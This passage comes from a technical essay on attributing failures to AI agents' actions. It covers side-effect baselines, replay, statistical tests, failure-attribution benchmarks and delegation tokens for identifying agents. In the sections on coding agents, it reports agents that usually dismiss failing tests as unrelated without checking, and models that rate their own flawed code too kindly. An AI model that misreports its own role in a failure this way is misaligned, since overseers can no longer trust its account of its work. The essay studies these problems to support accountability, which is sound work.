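Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested this on blowflies. When a fly's surroundings move to the right, a reflex turns the fly to the right, which keeps its view steady. When the fly itself turns left, its view also shifts to the right, but the reflex doesn't turn it back. Either movement switches the reflex off, or the fly predicts the shift its turn will cause and subtracts it from what it sees. To find out which, the researchers rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, so that a left turn shifted the view to the left. If movement switched the reflex off, the rotation would have made no difference, but the fly kept circling once it started moving. Subtraction would explain this. If a turn normally shifts the view by 10 units, subtracting the predicted 10 leaves 0. With the head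 reversed, the shift is −10, and subtracting 10 leaves −20, so the wrong prediction doubles the disturbance it should have canceled.

Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, describe similar evidence in humans. The brain responds less strongly to sound when people speak and hear themselves normally than when they hear a recording of the same speech, or a distorted version while speaking. In proposed models, the brain treats a sound as self-generated when it matches the brain's prediction. In more than a dozen studies, people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it showed less of this reduction. Whitford and Ford suggest that faulty predictions may help explain why some patients attribute their own sensations to somebody else.

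An agent could use the same method by writing down, before each action, what it expects to change. At 14:02 the first agent might have predicted that the limit would read 40, that 25 connections would stay open and that the database would refuse none. The reading taken two seconds after the command matched this prediction, but at 02:07 the database refused five connections. By the rule that applies to the fly, the agent would wrongly classify those refusals as an outside event. Subtracting the predicted changes from the observed ones leaves outside events and any of the agent's own effects that it failed to foresee, which include nearly all unintended side effects.

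A rule is a more useful prediction than a fixed forecast. If the agent had written "from now on, the database will refuse every connection beyond 40", it could have applied the rule the next morning, when programs tried to open 45 connections. The rule predicts five refusals, which is how many occurred. This match is good evidence, though a proxy with the same limit would produce the same number.

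Delay is another problem. According to *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch*, the brain predicts when a sensation should arrive, and the nervous system has to adjust these predictions when the usual delay changes. A person touching their own hand feels it almost at once and has had a lifetime of practice at predicting the sensation. The agent's effect came 12 hours after its action, once two other changes had created the conditions for it.

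### Doing nothing as the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to complete tasks without disturbing anything else. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

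Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, d measures how far the next state sₜ₊₁ is from a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

Comparing the world with its **starting state** counts every change since the agent began, including changes the agent didn't cause. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person at its end. An agent that loses reward for any lasting change learns to take the dish off the belt to prevent the person from eating it, even though the person would have eaten it without the agent.

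The **inaction** baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. A second example shows a different problem. A vase moves along a belt toward a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which researchers call offsetting.

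The **stepwise inaction** baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's action. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues project what would follow the action and what would follow doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on, and compare the two at every later step. An earlier method compared them at only one later moment, so it missed anything that happened afterward.

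The baselines give different results for the 14:02 command:

| Baseline | Situation without the command | Difference attributed to the command |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 25 connections, limit 100 | The failure, and the rise from 25 to 45 connections |
| No action during the whole run | 45 connections at 02:07, limit 100 | The failure |
| No action at 14:02, compared at once | 25 connections, limit 100 | The lower limit only |
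| No action at 14:02, continued to 02:07 | 45 connections, limit 100 | The failure |

At 14:02 the agent could not have continued the comparison correctly, because nobody had told it about the evening's deployment. By the next morning, the logs showed what the other programs had done.

Inaction during the whole run is probably the best of these baselines for an agent trying to tell whether it caused an event. The vase that returns to the belt is a serious problem for training, but the comparison correctly shows that the vase is whole because of the agent. The problem comes from penalizing a difference that the task was supposed to produce.

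The stepwise baseline can go wrong when an agent corrects itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that it is sometimes desirable for an agent to offset the effects of its actions, but the stepwise baseline discourages all offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, retell its example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that would knock over and break a vase if the door stayed open. The stepwise baseline counts the broken vase against the agent as soon as it opens the door, whether or not the agent then closes the door. Similarly, if the first agent had restored the limit to 100 at 14:08, a stepwise comparison continued from 14:02 would still attribute a failure to the first command, even though the failure never happened.

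Inaction is also the wrong baseline when an agent's job is to keep acting. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. Suppose the operator had assigned an agent to raise the connection limit whenever demand grew, and the agent stopped responding at 01:00. Compared with inaction, the agent changed nothing, even though the orders would not have failed if it had done its job. Lindner and colleagues suggest using experts' knowledge to design a safe baseline for such tasks, but say this can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

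"Without the agent" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody worked on the task or that an engineer did it instead. If the engineer would have followed the same guide and chosen 40, the failure depended on the task being done, not on who did it. Both comparisons are legitimate, so the agent should state which one it used.

Finally, in some systems almost any action changes almost everything. Differences of a few milliseconds may determine which five connections the database refuses. Just by reading the old limit, the agent could have changed the sequence of later events so that a different customer lost an order. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal to compare coarser features, which here could mean the number of refusals instead of the customers' names. They warn that coarse features can also be sensitive to such small changes.

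### Reverting the change and trying again

The most direct practical test is to undo the action and see whether the failure goes away. It is easy to do badly. By 09:00 the nightly job has probably finished and closed its 10 connections. An engineer raises the limit to 100, retries the orders and sees them succeed. But they would have succeeded anyway:

| Limit | 35 connections wanted | 45 connections wanted |
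|---|---|---|
| 40 | Succeed | Fail |
| 100 | Succeed | Succeed |

The two limits give different results only in the right-hand column, so the engineer first has to recreate the demand of 45 connections and confirm that the orders fail with the limit at 40. If the orders then succeed at 100 and fail again at 40, it is unlikely that something else that happened to change at the same moment explains the results.

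Reapplying a harmful setting to a live system may cause it to lose more orders, so the engineer should run the test on a copy. Some actions have effects that can't be reversed. An agent can't recall an email that people have read, and restoring a deleted file from a backup doesn't undo the decisions people made while it was missing.

### Replaying from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. If the operator has one from 14:00, an engineer can replay the night on separate machines:

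1. Restore the snapshot.
2. Replay all the recorded events, including the limit change, and check that the orders fail.
3. Restore the snapshot again and replay the events without the limit change.
4. Compare the results.

If the orders succeed in the second step, the copy lacks some condition that was necessary for the failure, so the comparison can't show whether the agent caused it.

The engineer also has to decide what replaces the missing action. Later steps in the first agent's run depended on a reply from the database, so deleting the call may crash the run. Hu and colleagues propose removing or neutralizing a party's relevant decisions while preserving its role and keeping other conditions fixed where this makes sense. Here the agent could still check the database's settings but leave the limit unchanged.

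Language models make the replay harder because the same input can produce different outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that traditional debugging methods assume largely deterministic components. Suppose the second agent read the limit of 40 before deciding to open 10 connections. If the engineer replays the events with a limit of 100 but reuses the recorded decision, the agent still opens 10 connections, when it might have opened 70 under the new limit. If the engineer calls the model again, it can respond to the new limit, but it may also choose differently for reasons unrelated to the limit. To separate these effects, the engineer has to run the replay repeatedly with each limit and compare the failure rates.

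Outside services cause similar trouble. The engineer can restore the company's database, but not a payment provider's. To avoid charging customers twice, the replay has to use recorded replies instead of contacting the provider again, and those replies may not fit the changed history.

Replays are expensive, which limits how many actions an engineer can test. For a run with 60 tool calls, removing each call in turn and replaying the run 20 times per call takes 1,200 replays, and testing pairs of actions would take more. Liao and colleagues cite this expense as a drawback of replay. Their own system asks a language model to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. This is cheaper, but the model's answer is only an inferred record. Replay doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, re-running from suspected steps raised the share of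 correctly identified steps only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Holding back a control group

An operator can avoid reconstructing the past by planning a staged rollout. Suppose a company has 200 similar databases and an agent proposes to lower the limit on all of them. The operator picks 20 at random, lowers the limit on those, and leaves the other 180 unchanged as a control group. Deployments, nightly jobs and growing demand affect both groups, so the control group shows what happens without the change.

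If 6 of the 20 changed databases refuse connections overnight and 9 of the other 180 do, the rates are 30% and 5%. The operator can stop there and leave the 180 unchanged. However, the groups have to remain separate. If programs refused by a changed database try an unchanged one instead, the change also causes failures in the control group, and the difference in rates understates its effect. The operator must also wait long enough for failures to appear, since a comparison at 14:10 would have found none in either group.

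The orders database in the example has no identical copy to compare it with, so this test can't explain its failure after the fact. Even with 200 databases, a control group can show how often the change leads to failures, but not which of the six databases would have failed without it.

### A test that fails some of the time

Software developers face this question when an automated test is flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose an agent changes some code and a flaky test then seems to fail more often.

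| Version | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| New code | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

The agent first needs to know whether the difference could be luck. Fisher's exact test takes the total of seven failures as fixed and assumes that the version made no difference. If chance scattered those failures among the 70 runs, five or more would land in the 20 runs of the new code with a probability of about 0.018. This is a one-sided test because it considers only an increase. The 0.018 is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the agent's change is harmless, not the probability that the change is harmless.

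The evidence is also weaker if the agent found it by searching through many test results. If 500 flaky tests ran before and after the change, chance alone could produce up to about nine results as extreme as this one.

Suppose the increase is real. Some failures on the new code would still have happened on the old code. In 100 runs, the rates give 25 failures on the new code and 4 on the old, an excess of 21. The excess fraction is

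(0.25 − 0.04) / 0.25 = 0.84

Under two assumptions, any given failure on the new code has an 84% chance of being due to the change. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of necessity. They define it as the probability that an event would not have happened without the action, given that both the action and the event happened, and show that it equals the excess fraction under those assumptions.

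One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects failures differs between the two sets of runs. Suppose the old code ran on a quiet machine at night and the new code ran on a busy one in the afternoon. Suppose also that the old code would have failed in 3 of the 20 afternoon runs because the machine was busy. If those 3 runs are among the 5 in which the new code failed, only 2 failures depended on the change, and the probability of necessity falls from 0.84 to 0.40. The agent can guard against this by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

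The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the change never turned a failure into a pass. Without it, but still assuming no confounding, we can only conclude from the two failure rates that the probability lies between 0.84 and 1. At most 4 of the 25 failures would also have happened with the old code, so at least 21 depended on the change. But the new code may have fixed the 4 old failures and introduced 25 others, in which case all 25 depended on the change.

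Knowing how the code works can narrow such ranges. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds. An individual failure may also contain more direct evidence, such as an error message from a function that exists only in the new code. That message gives the agent a much better reason to attribute the failure to its change than the average of 0.84 does.

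The probability of necessity is a but-for measure, so it has the same weakness with overdetermination. For the two limits of 40, it would be 0 for each agent. Halpern and Pearl therefore treat necessary causation as related to actual causation but different from it.

All these figures are calculated as if the rates of 0.04 and 0.25 were exact, but seven failures are far too few to estimate them precisely. With one failure fewer on the new code, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.018. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of 1.3 to 30 for the ratio between the two failure rates and 0.24 to 0.97 for the excess fraction. Even these intervals are rough, because the old code failed only twice. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a ratio above 2 before holding somebody liable, which corresponds to an excess fraction above one half. The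 observed ratio is 6.25, but its interval includes values below 2.

More runs would make the estimate more precise, and automated tests are usually easy to repeat. If the agent ran the old code 500 times and the new code 200 times and found the same rates, the range for the excess fraction would shrink to between 0.74 and 0.90.

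## How accurately language models find the responsible step

To replay a run without one of its actions, someone first has to choose which action to remove. Testing every call in a long run is impractical, so an agent investigating itself has to read the log and pick the step most likely to have caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and they mostly test it on logs in which several agents take turns working on one question.

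### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs in which teams of AI agents worked on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of tasks for AI assistants. In 126 of the runs, software had assembled the team for the question. The other 58 runs used Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose five agents have fixed roles, such as operating a web browser or reading local files.

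Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, they count the earliest. Three experts read the logs and identified the responsible agent, the step where the error occurred and the reason for the failure. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They didn't rerun the systems, so the labels rest on their judgment of what a correction would have done.

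The benchmark compares three ways of using a language model to find the error:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a decisive mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

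OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It identified the responsible step most accurately when it read the log step by step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%, barely better than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. When it read the whole log at once, it found the step only 8.7% of the time. These averages cover both kinds of system, and tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

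The assembled teams took at most 10 steps, which makes the responsible step fairly easy to guess. On Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods' accuracy at finding it fell to nearly zero.

An approximate answer can still save work. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the error in 43.1% of cases. An engineer could test only the step it picked and the five on either side. At 20 replays per step, testing those 11 steps would take 220 replays, compared with 2,600 for every step in a 130-step log, but would miss the error more than half the time.

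The methods were also better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often. This helps a developer choose which agent to improve, but an agent checking whether it broke the orders at 02:07 needs the right answer for that one failure.

### What a fuller log adds

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs, along with the instructions, messages and tool results that each agent received. The runs come from Magentic-One, from automatically assembled teams, and from SWE-agent, a single coding agent.

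The best method that used only the log was an agent that could look up parts of the log as needed. It found the responsible step in 30% of cases with full logs and 17% with outputs alone, and the responsible agent in 66% and 54%. Chen and colleagues describe the 13-percentage-point gain for steps as 76%, which is the relative increase. The investigating agent also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its step accuracy with full logs fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

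An action log that records only calls, arguments and results may therefore lack the information needed to find the responsible step. If the first agent chose a limit of 40 because of a guide it had read, an investigator needs to see the guide as well as the command.

TraceElephant also shows that models find early errors especially hard to identify. In Magentic-One's runs, models identified 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors were early. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later steps fail. Similarly, in the database example, nothing went wrong for twelve hours after the limit was changed.

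### Training a model on known failures

A developer can also train a model specifically for this task, but this requires many failed runs in which the responsible step is known. AgenTracer is one such model. Its developers produced labeled runs by replaying failed runs with changes and by inserting faults into runs, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). The position of an inserted fault is known, but inserted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

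Jiang and colleagues tested AgenTracer on an extended version of TracerTraj, a collection by AgenTracer's developers that covers coding, mathematics and general tasks. AgenTracer identified the responsible agent in 62.7% of the runs and the responsible step in 22.4%.

Their own model, ASCon, is much smaller. A text encoder first turns each step into a list of numbers. A small network then combines each step with the steps before it, which help show whether it was reasonable. Separately, it combines each step with the steps after it, which show what it may have led to. It also combines everything each agent did, to assess each step against that agent's role. It then assigns every agent and every step a probability of being at fault, and selects the agent and the step with the highest probabilities.

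After training on 3,208 runs, ASCon identified the right agent in 81.0% of 790 test runs and the right step in 63.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general-purpose model, identified the right step in 32.7% of the same runs. But the training and test runs came from the same collection, built from six agent systems. On Who&When, which was not in ASCon's training data, ASCon's accuracy fell to 45.7% for the agent and 20.1% for the step, compared with 58.7% and 22.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

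The two models worked better together. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's probabilities to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input, the larger model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. ASCon evidently detected useful signs that the larger model did not. But a probability comes with no explanation for an engineer to check, so ASCon seems better suited to proposing steps than to making the final decision.

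### Following the error through the run

The method of Liao and colleagues needs no special training. It resembles a search through a provenance graph:

1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Work backward to the earlier steps whose information fed into it.
3. Go forward through those steps and have a language model mark where a mistake enters, and where agents pass it on, change it or correct it.
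4. Separately, look for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress.
5. Keep at most four suspected steps, and ask the model whether a minimal repair of each would have saved the run.

With GPT-4o, this method found the responsible step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of the logs from assembled teams. It found the responsible agent in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively. On the Magentic-One logs, most of the step accuracy came from the backward and forward tracing. When the method used only the search for loops, step accuracy on those logs fell to 1.7%.

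Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. The method includes rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the planner and the agent that carries out the plan. Such rules can help a model match the experts' labels without making it better at identifying what caused the failure. Newer models also scored lower than GPT-4o with this method, possibly because Liao and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4o.

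### The best published figures

This table compares step accuracy on all 184 Who&When logs. The two DeepSeek results come from Jiang and colleagues. The others are averages of Liao and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of system, weighted by the number of logs from each kind.

| Method | Model | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| Random guess | None | 14.4% |
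| Step by step | GPT-4o | 14.4% |
| Whole log at once | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.3% |
| AgenTracer | Its own trained model | 32.1% |
| Whole log with ASCon's probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.5% |
| Following the error | GPT-4o | 44.6% |

The top two results differ by only two logs, and the tests may have used different conditions, so neither method is clearly better. Test conditions do affect the scores. Jiang and colleagues measured 26.6% for AgenTracer on the same benchmark, while Liao and colleagues' figures give 32.1%.

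On Who&When, the best methods name the wrong step more than half the time. The highest accuracy on TraceElephant, reached with replay, is 33.3%. Of these results, only ASCon's 63.3% on TracerTraj is above 50%, and it depends on training with similar runs.

These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did considerably better than GPT-4o with the whole-log method, so stronger models might raise the scores further, and 45% isn't necessarily the limit of what current models can do.

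### Intervening and rerunning

*DoVer* (2025) treats a model's answer as a hypothesis to test. It divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, changes something at the suspected point, and reruns the system from there. If the system still fails in the same way, the hypothesis loses support.

The tests covered web searches and mathematics problems, with agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen3. The system has to save its state to restart from a chosen step, and adding this to existing systems took considerable engineering work. A language model judged part of the outcome, including whether the agents had carried out the intervention and how much progress they then made, so some of the evidence from even these tests is inferred records.

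A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause. If an engineer had raised the connection limit to 100 at 01:59, the orders would have gone through. So the failure was still avoidable at 01:59, but nobody did anything then that caused it. An intervention shows that an agent's action mattered only if it removes or corrects that action, because a helpful instruction added later can rescue a run whatever went wrong earlier.

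### The assumption of a single responsible step

The failed orders had three causes. A benchmark that accepts only one answer needs a convention for which cause counts as correct, and benchmarks use different conventions.

Who&When's rule would pick the limit change, because it came first. TraceElephant uses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, TraceElephant assigns the failure to the checker. That rule would exclude the limit change, because somebody could have raised the limit at any time that evening, and would probably pick the nightly job. The same answer from a model could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

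Experts applying the same rule don't always agree on the responsible step. TraceElephant's annotators first worked independently, and Chen and colleagues measured their agreement as 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) let annotators disagree. In 289 logs, three experts marked every step they thought had led to the failure and explained what the agent should have done instead. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. One reason is that they imagined different correct runs. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will place the first mistake at a different step from an expert who would have accepted starting with code. This is the baseline problem again, because each expert compares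 the run with a different alternative.

In and colleagues sampled several answers from a model and found that the answers covered many of the experts' views. They conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks mostly reflect the benchmarks' design. That conclusion is too strong for an agent that needs to identify what it caused, because several answers are more likely than one to include a step that some expert marked, and the experts' marks are judgments that nobody has checked by rerunning the system. The study does support reporting several suspected steps, with a reason for each.

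*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined 188 runs in which a coding agent's code change failed its tests. It looked for key faulty claims, meaning false statements by the agent whose correction would have given it a chance to avoid a defect. It found one such claim in 80 runs, two to four in 47, and none in 61. Looking for only one responsible step would therefore have been incomplete in a quarter of the runs.

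Most of the agents' false claims were harmless. In the failed runs, only about one in 26 false claims was a key claim. So if an agent rereads its log after a failure and finds a mistake, that mistake is probably not the cause.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Every log in these tests comes from a run known to have failed and contains the responsible step, so a model never has to answer "none of these steps". But an agent asked about the failed orders may not have caused them. A method like ASCon, which returns the most probable step, would name one of the agent's steps even if an outside fault had caused the failure.

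A better test of whether an agent can tell if it caused a failure would include logs from agents that had no part in the failure, and measure how often a model wrongly identifies them as responsible. High accuracy on failed runs is weak evidence that this error rate is low.

Most of the tasks also have a correct answer or a set of tests that shows whether the run succeeded. A wrong answer to a web research question appears at the end of the log, whereas the failed orders never appeared in the first agent's log. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can connect an action to a failure like that by combining logs from several systems. The low scores for Magentic-One's early errors suggest that delayed effects in outside systems would be harder to trace, but that difficulty has not been measured.

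### When the suspect is the agent itself

Coding agents often face a simple version of this question when a test fails after they change some code. Their change may have caused the failure, or the test may have been failing already.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each build 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages. At every stage, the agent received a new request and continued from its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the result, but nobody told the agent whether it had passed.

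In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran was still failing when it stopped. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage only 23 times. Language models assigned these labels, and a human reviewer agreed with 41 of the 44 labels checked for this kind of evidence.

Some of the dismissals were probably correct. Of all the stages that ended with a failing test, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests of the new behavior. The study doesn't report how many dismissals were false, so 87.5% is how often agents denied responsibility, whether or not they were right.

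Running the test on the starting code is the right first check, but from the second stage on, that code includes the agent's own earlier work, so the agent can still be at fault if the test fails there. Of the failed later stages, 72.9% involved defects left over from earlier ones. In the stages that followed a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. To rule itself out, an agent has to find the change that first made the test fail and check who wrote it.

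Agents shouldn't assume by default that a failure existed before they acted. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which also gives agents a series of requests, the most common kind of first failure for every model was breaking something that had worked before. This made up 37–55% of first failures, but the figures are rough because language models assigned the categories. In FeatureArc, only 3.3% of runs whose finished feature worked had broken older behavior. The two results are compatible because BOBA's figures are shares of failures, while FeatureArc's is a share of largely successful runs.

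*ANTE* (2026) contains an example of better practice. An agent reports that 13 tests fail without its change, all because of network errors, and concludes that it introduced no new failures. It should also compare the names of the failing tests, since a change could fix one of the 13 and break a different test without altering the total.

Besides failing to run a check, an agent might judge the evidence too kindly when its own work is in question. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking ten models to rate actions, such as code changes, for correctness or risk. Sometimes the action appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and sometimes the user presented the identical action in a new conversation.

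The models tended to rate an action as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own reply. For code changes, Khullar and colleagues calculated the probability that a correct change would receive a higher rating than an incorrect one. The probability was 0.99 when the model rated the change in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the change in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in one reply. The models mostly overrated their incorrect changes, which are the ones an investigation needs to catch.

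Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code did little to bias its rating of that code. The bias appeared mainly when the code was in the model's own turn, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. Having the model reason more before rating the code didn't reliably reduce the bias.

These results suggest having a fresh session review the log. In the database example, the 09:00 session would already have this advantage, because it would read the 14:02 command in a log rather than in its own conversation. However, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple settings and did not test long agent runs or conversations that a harness had summarized.

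Khullar and colleagues asked whether an action was correct or risky, not whether it caused a later event. The failure-attribution benchmarks don't fill this gap, because their models read the logs as outside investigators. In Who&When, GPT-4o examined many runs by agents also based on GPT-4o, but it received the runs as text to analyze, and Khullar and colleagues found the least bias in that arrangement.

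No one has measured whether models overlook their own steps as causes more often than other agents' steps. A direct test would be to show a model the same failed runs twice, once as its own conversation and once as another agent's log, and compare how often it names the responsible step.

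## Attribution when several agents and people change the same system

The logs in those benchmarks record which agent took each step, but a shared system's logs often don't, so an investigator may have to work out who acted before asking what the action caused.

### Shared accounts, borrowed credentials and approvals

The orders database recorded that the account `ops_shared` lowered the limit at 14:02. If three agents and five engineers can use that account, any of the eight could have made the change, and each agent may have had several runs open at the time. An agent can be fairly sure it made the change if its own action log shows the same command at the same second. If the command isn't there, the agent can rule itself out only if its log is complete. An engineer who typed the command by hand has no action log to check.

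Many agents have no account of their own and use the credentials of the person who started them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) calls this impersonation. It extends OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. Under impersonation, the service can't tell the program from the person. If a user named Maria lends the first agent her credentials, every log entry names Maria, whether she or the agent chose the number 40.

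Approvals can also make the record unclear. Suppose the harness asks Maria before the agent changes a setting, and she clicks "allow". The agent performed the action and Maria authorized it, but an entry that reads "approved by Maria" doesn't show what she knew. She may have seen the exact command, a vague description such as "tidy up database configuration", or a request to allow all changes for the rest of the session.

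Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose separate records for conversations with the user, actions, delegations and changes in permissions. In one of their examples, a user's approval extends an agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. The permission record names the user as the actor, while the action record names the agent. An investigator can therefore distinguish who approved a change from who made it.

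An approval is better evidence if it covers only one exact action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this for purchases with a signed authorization that includes a hash of the transaction. A harness could do the same for the command that sets the limit to 40. If the agent then set it to 30, the hash would not match, and nobody could claim that Maria had approved the change.

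### One identity for each run

An operator can avoid much of this confusion by giving every run its own short-lived credential. Kuehlewind and Birkholz tie the credential to a secret key that the agent's program generates and keeps. They rule out bearer credentials, which anyone with a copy can use.

The run's identity alone doesn't show whose authority it used. OAuth token exchange can put both names into one access token, a digital pass that a program sends with each request:

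1. The harness sends an authorization server one token that identifies Maria and another that identifies the agent's run.
2. The server checks both tokens and applies the operator's rules about who may act for whom.
3. It issues a new token that names Maria as the subject and the run as the actor.
4. The harness sends the new token with its request, and the service can log both names.

For the limit change, the relevant part of the token could look like this:

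```
{
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-run-R-318" }
}
```

The `act` claim identifies who is acting, and the outer `sub` identifies the person they are acting for. If the harness sends only Maria's token in the first step, the new token can't express delegation, and the service again receives only Maria's identity.

When a sub-agent exchanges the token for one of its own, the server can nest the earlier actor inside the new `act` claim. The sub-agent is then the outermost actor, and run R-318 is one level below it. An investigator can trace the chain back to Maria. But Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, because they are included only for information.

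The chain of earlier actors is weaker evidence than the outermost name. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that reissuing a token doesn't mean the server has authenticated the earlier actors itself. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges. Two services could therefore handle the same history differently.

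Some operators infer the actor from the application's registration instead. McGuinness explains that this fails when one registration serves several agents. His draft keeps three identities apart:

| Field | What it identifies | Value for the limit change |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The registered application | The company's agent platform |
| `sub` | Whose authority the request uses | Maria |
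| `act.sub` | Who makes the request | Run R-318 |

The draft also requires the actor's name to appear with the name of the organization that assigned it, since two companies could both have an "agent 42". An optional label can mark the actor as an AI agent.

Even a good token helps only where services record it. In the trace of the limit change, a web service wrote to the database. If that service receives the token but connects to the database as `ops_shared`, the database logs only the shared account, so the web service has to record Maria's name, the run and the time of the write in its own log.

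Delegation tokens can also help rule out agents that couldn't have made a change. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some credentials use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it has. If a sub-agent held only a credential for reading the database, and the service enforced that limit, the sub-agent can't have used it to change a setting. The survey also describes a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid. The log then needs to show which chain was used, because the agent may have been working for either of two people.

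### Proposals and their adoption

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that it has permission for the actions it takes. According to *Provable Authority*, Chan and colleagues make a related proposal to give instances of AI systems identifiers that link them to accountable parties. For attribution, the identifier should distinguish individual runs, because an identifier for a company's agent as a whole would not separate a session at 09:00 from one at 14:02.

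In 2026 these ideas were furthest along in payments. Besides Google's protocol, *Provable Authority* lists one from OpenAI and Stripe for purchases by agents and one from Visa that lets merchants verify an agent's identity. Their existence doesn't show how many merchants or agents use them, and none is designed for changes to a database. The proposals by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues are working drafts that may still change or lapse. An operator can already use the `act` claim inside its own systems, but can't count on an outside service to process it, let alone log it.

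### Recovering the author from the text

Sometimes the logs are gone and only the text remains, such as a report that several agents wrote and somebody pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover which agent wrote each part.

Each agent has a secret key. A language model writes in short pieces, often parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The method uses the agent's key to shift these probabilities, making some pieces slightly more common. The shift is hard to detect in one sentence but accumulates over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a 64-piece window along the text, measures how well each key fits, and looks for places where the best-fitting key changes.

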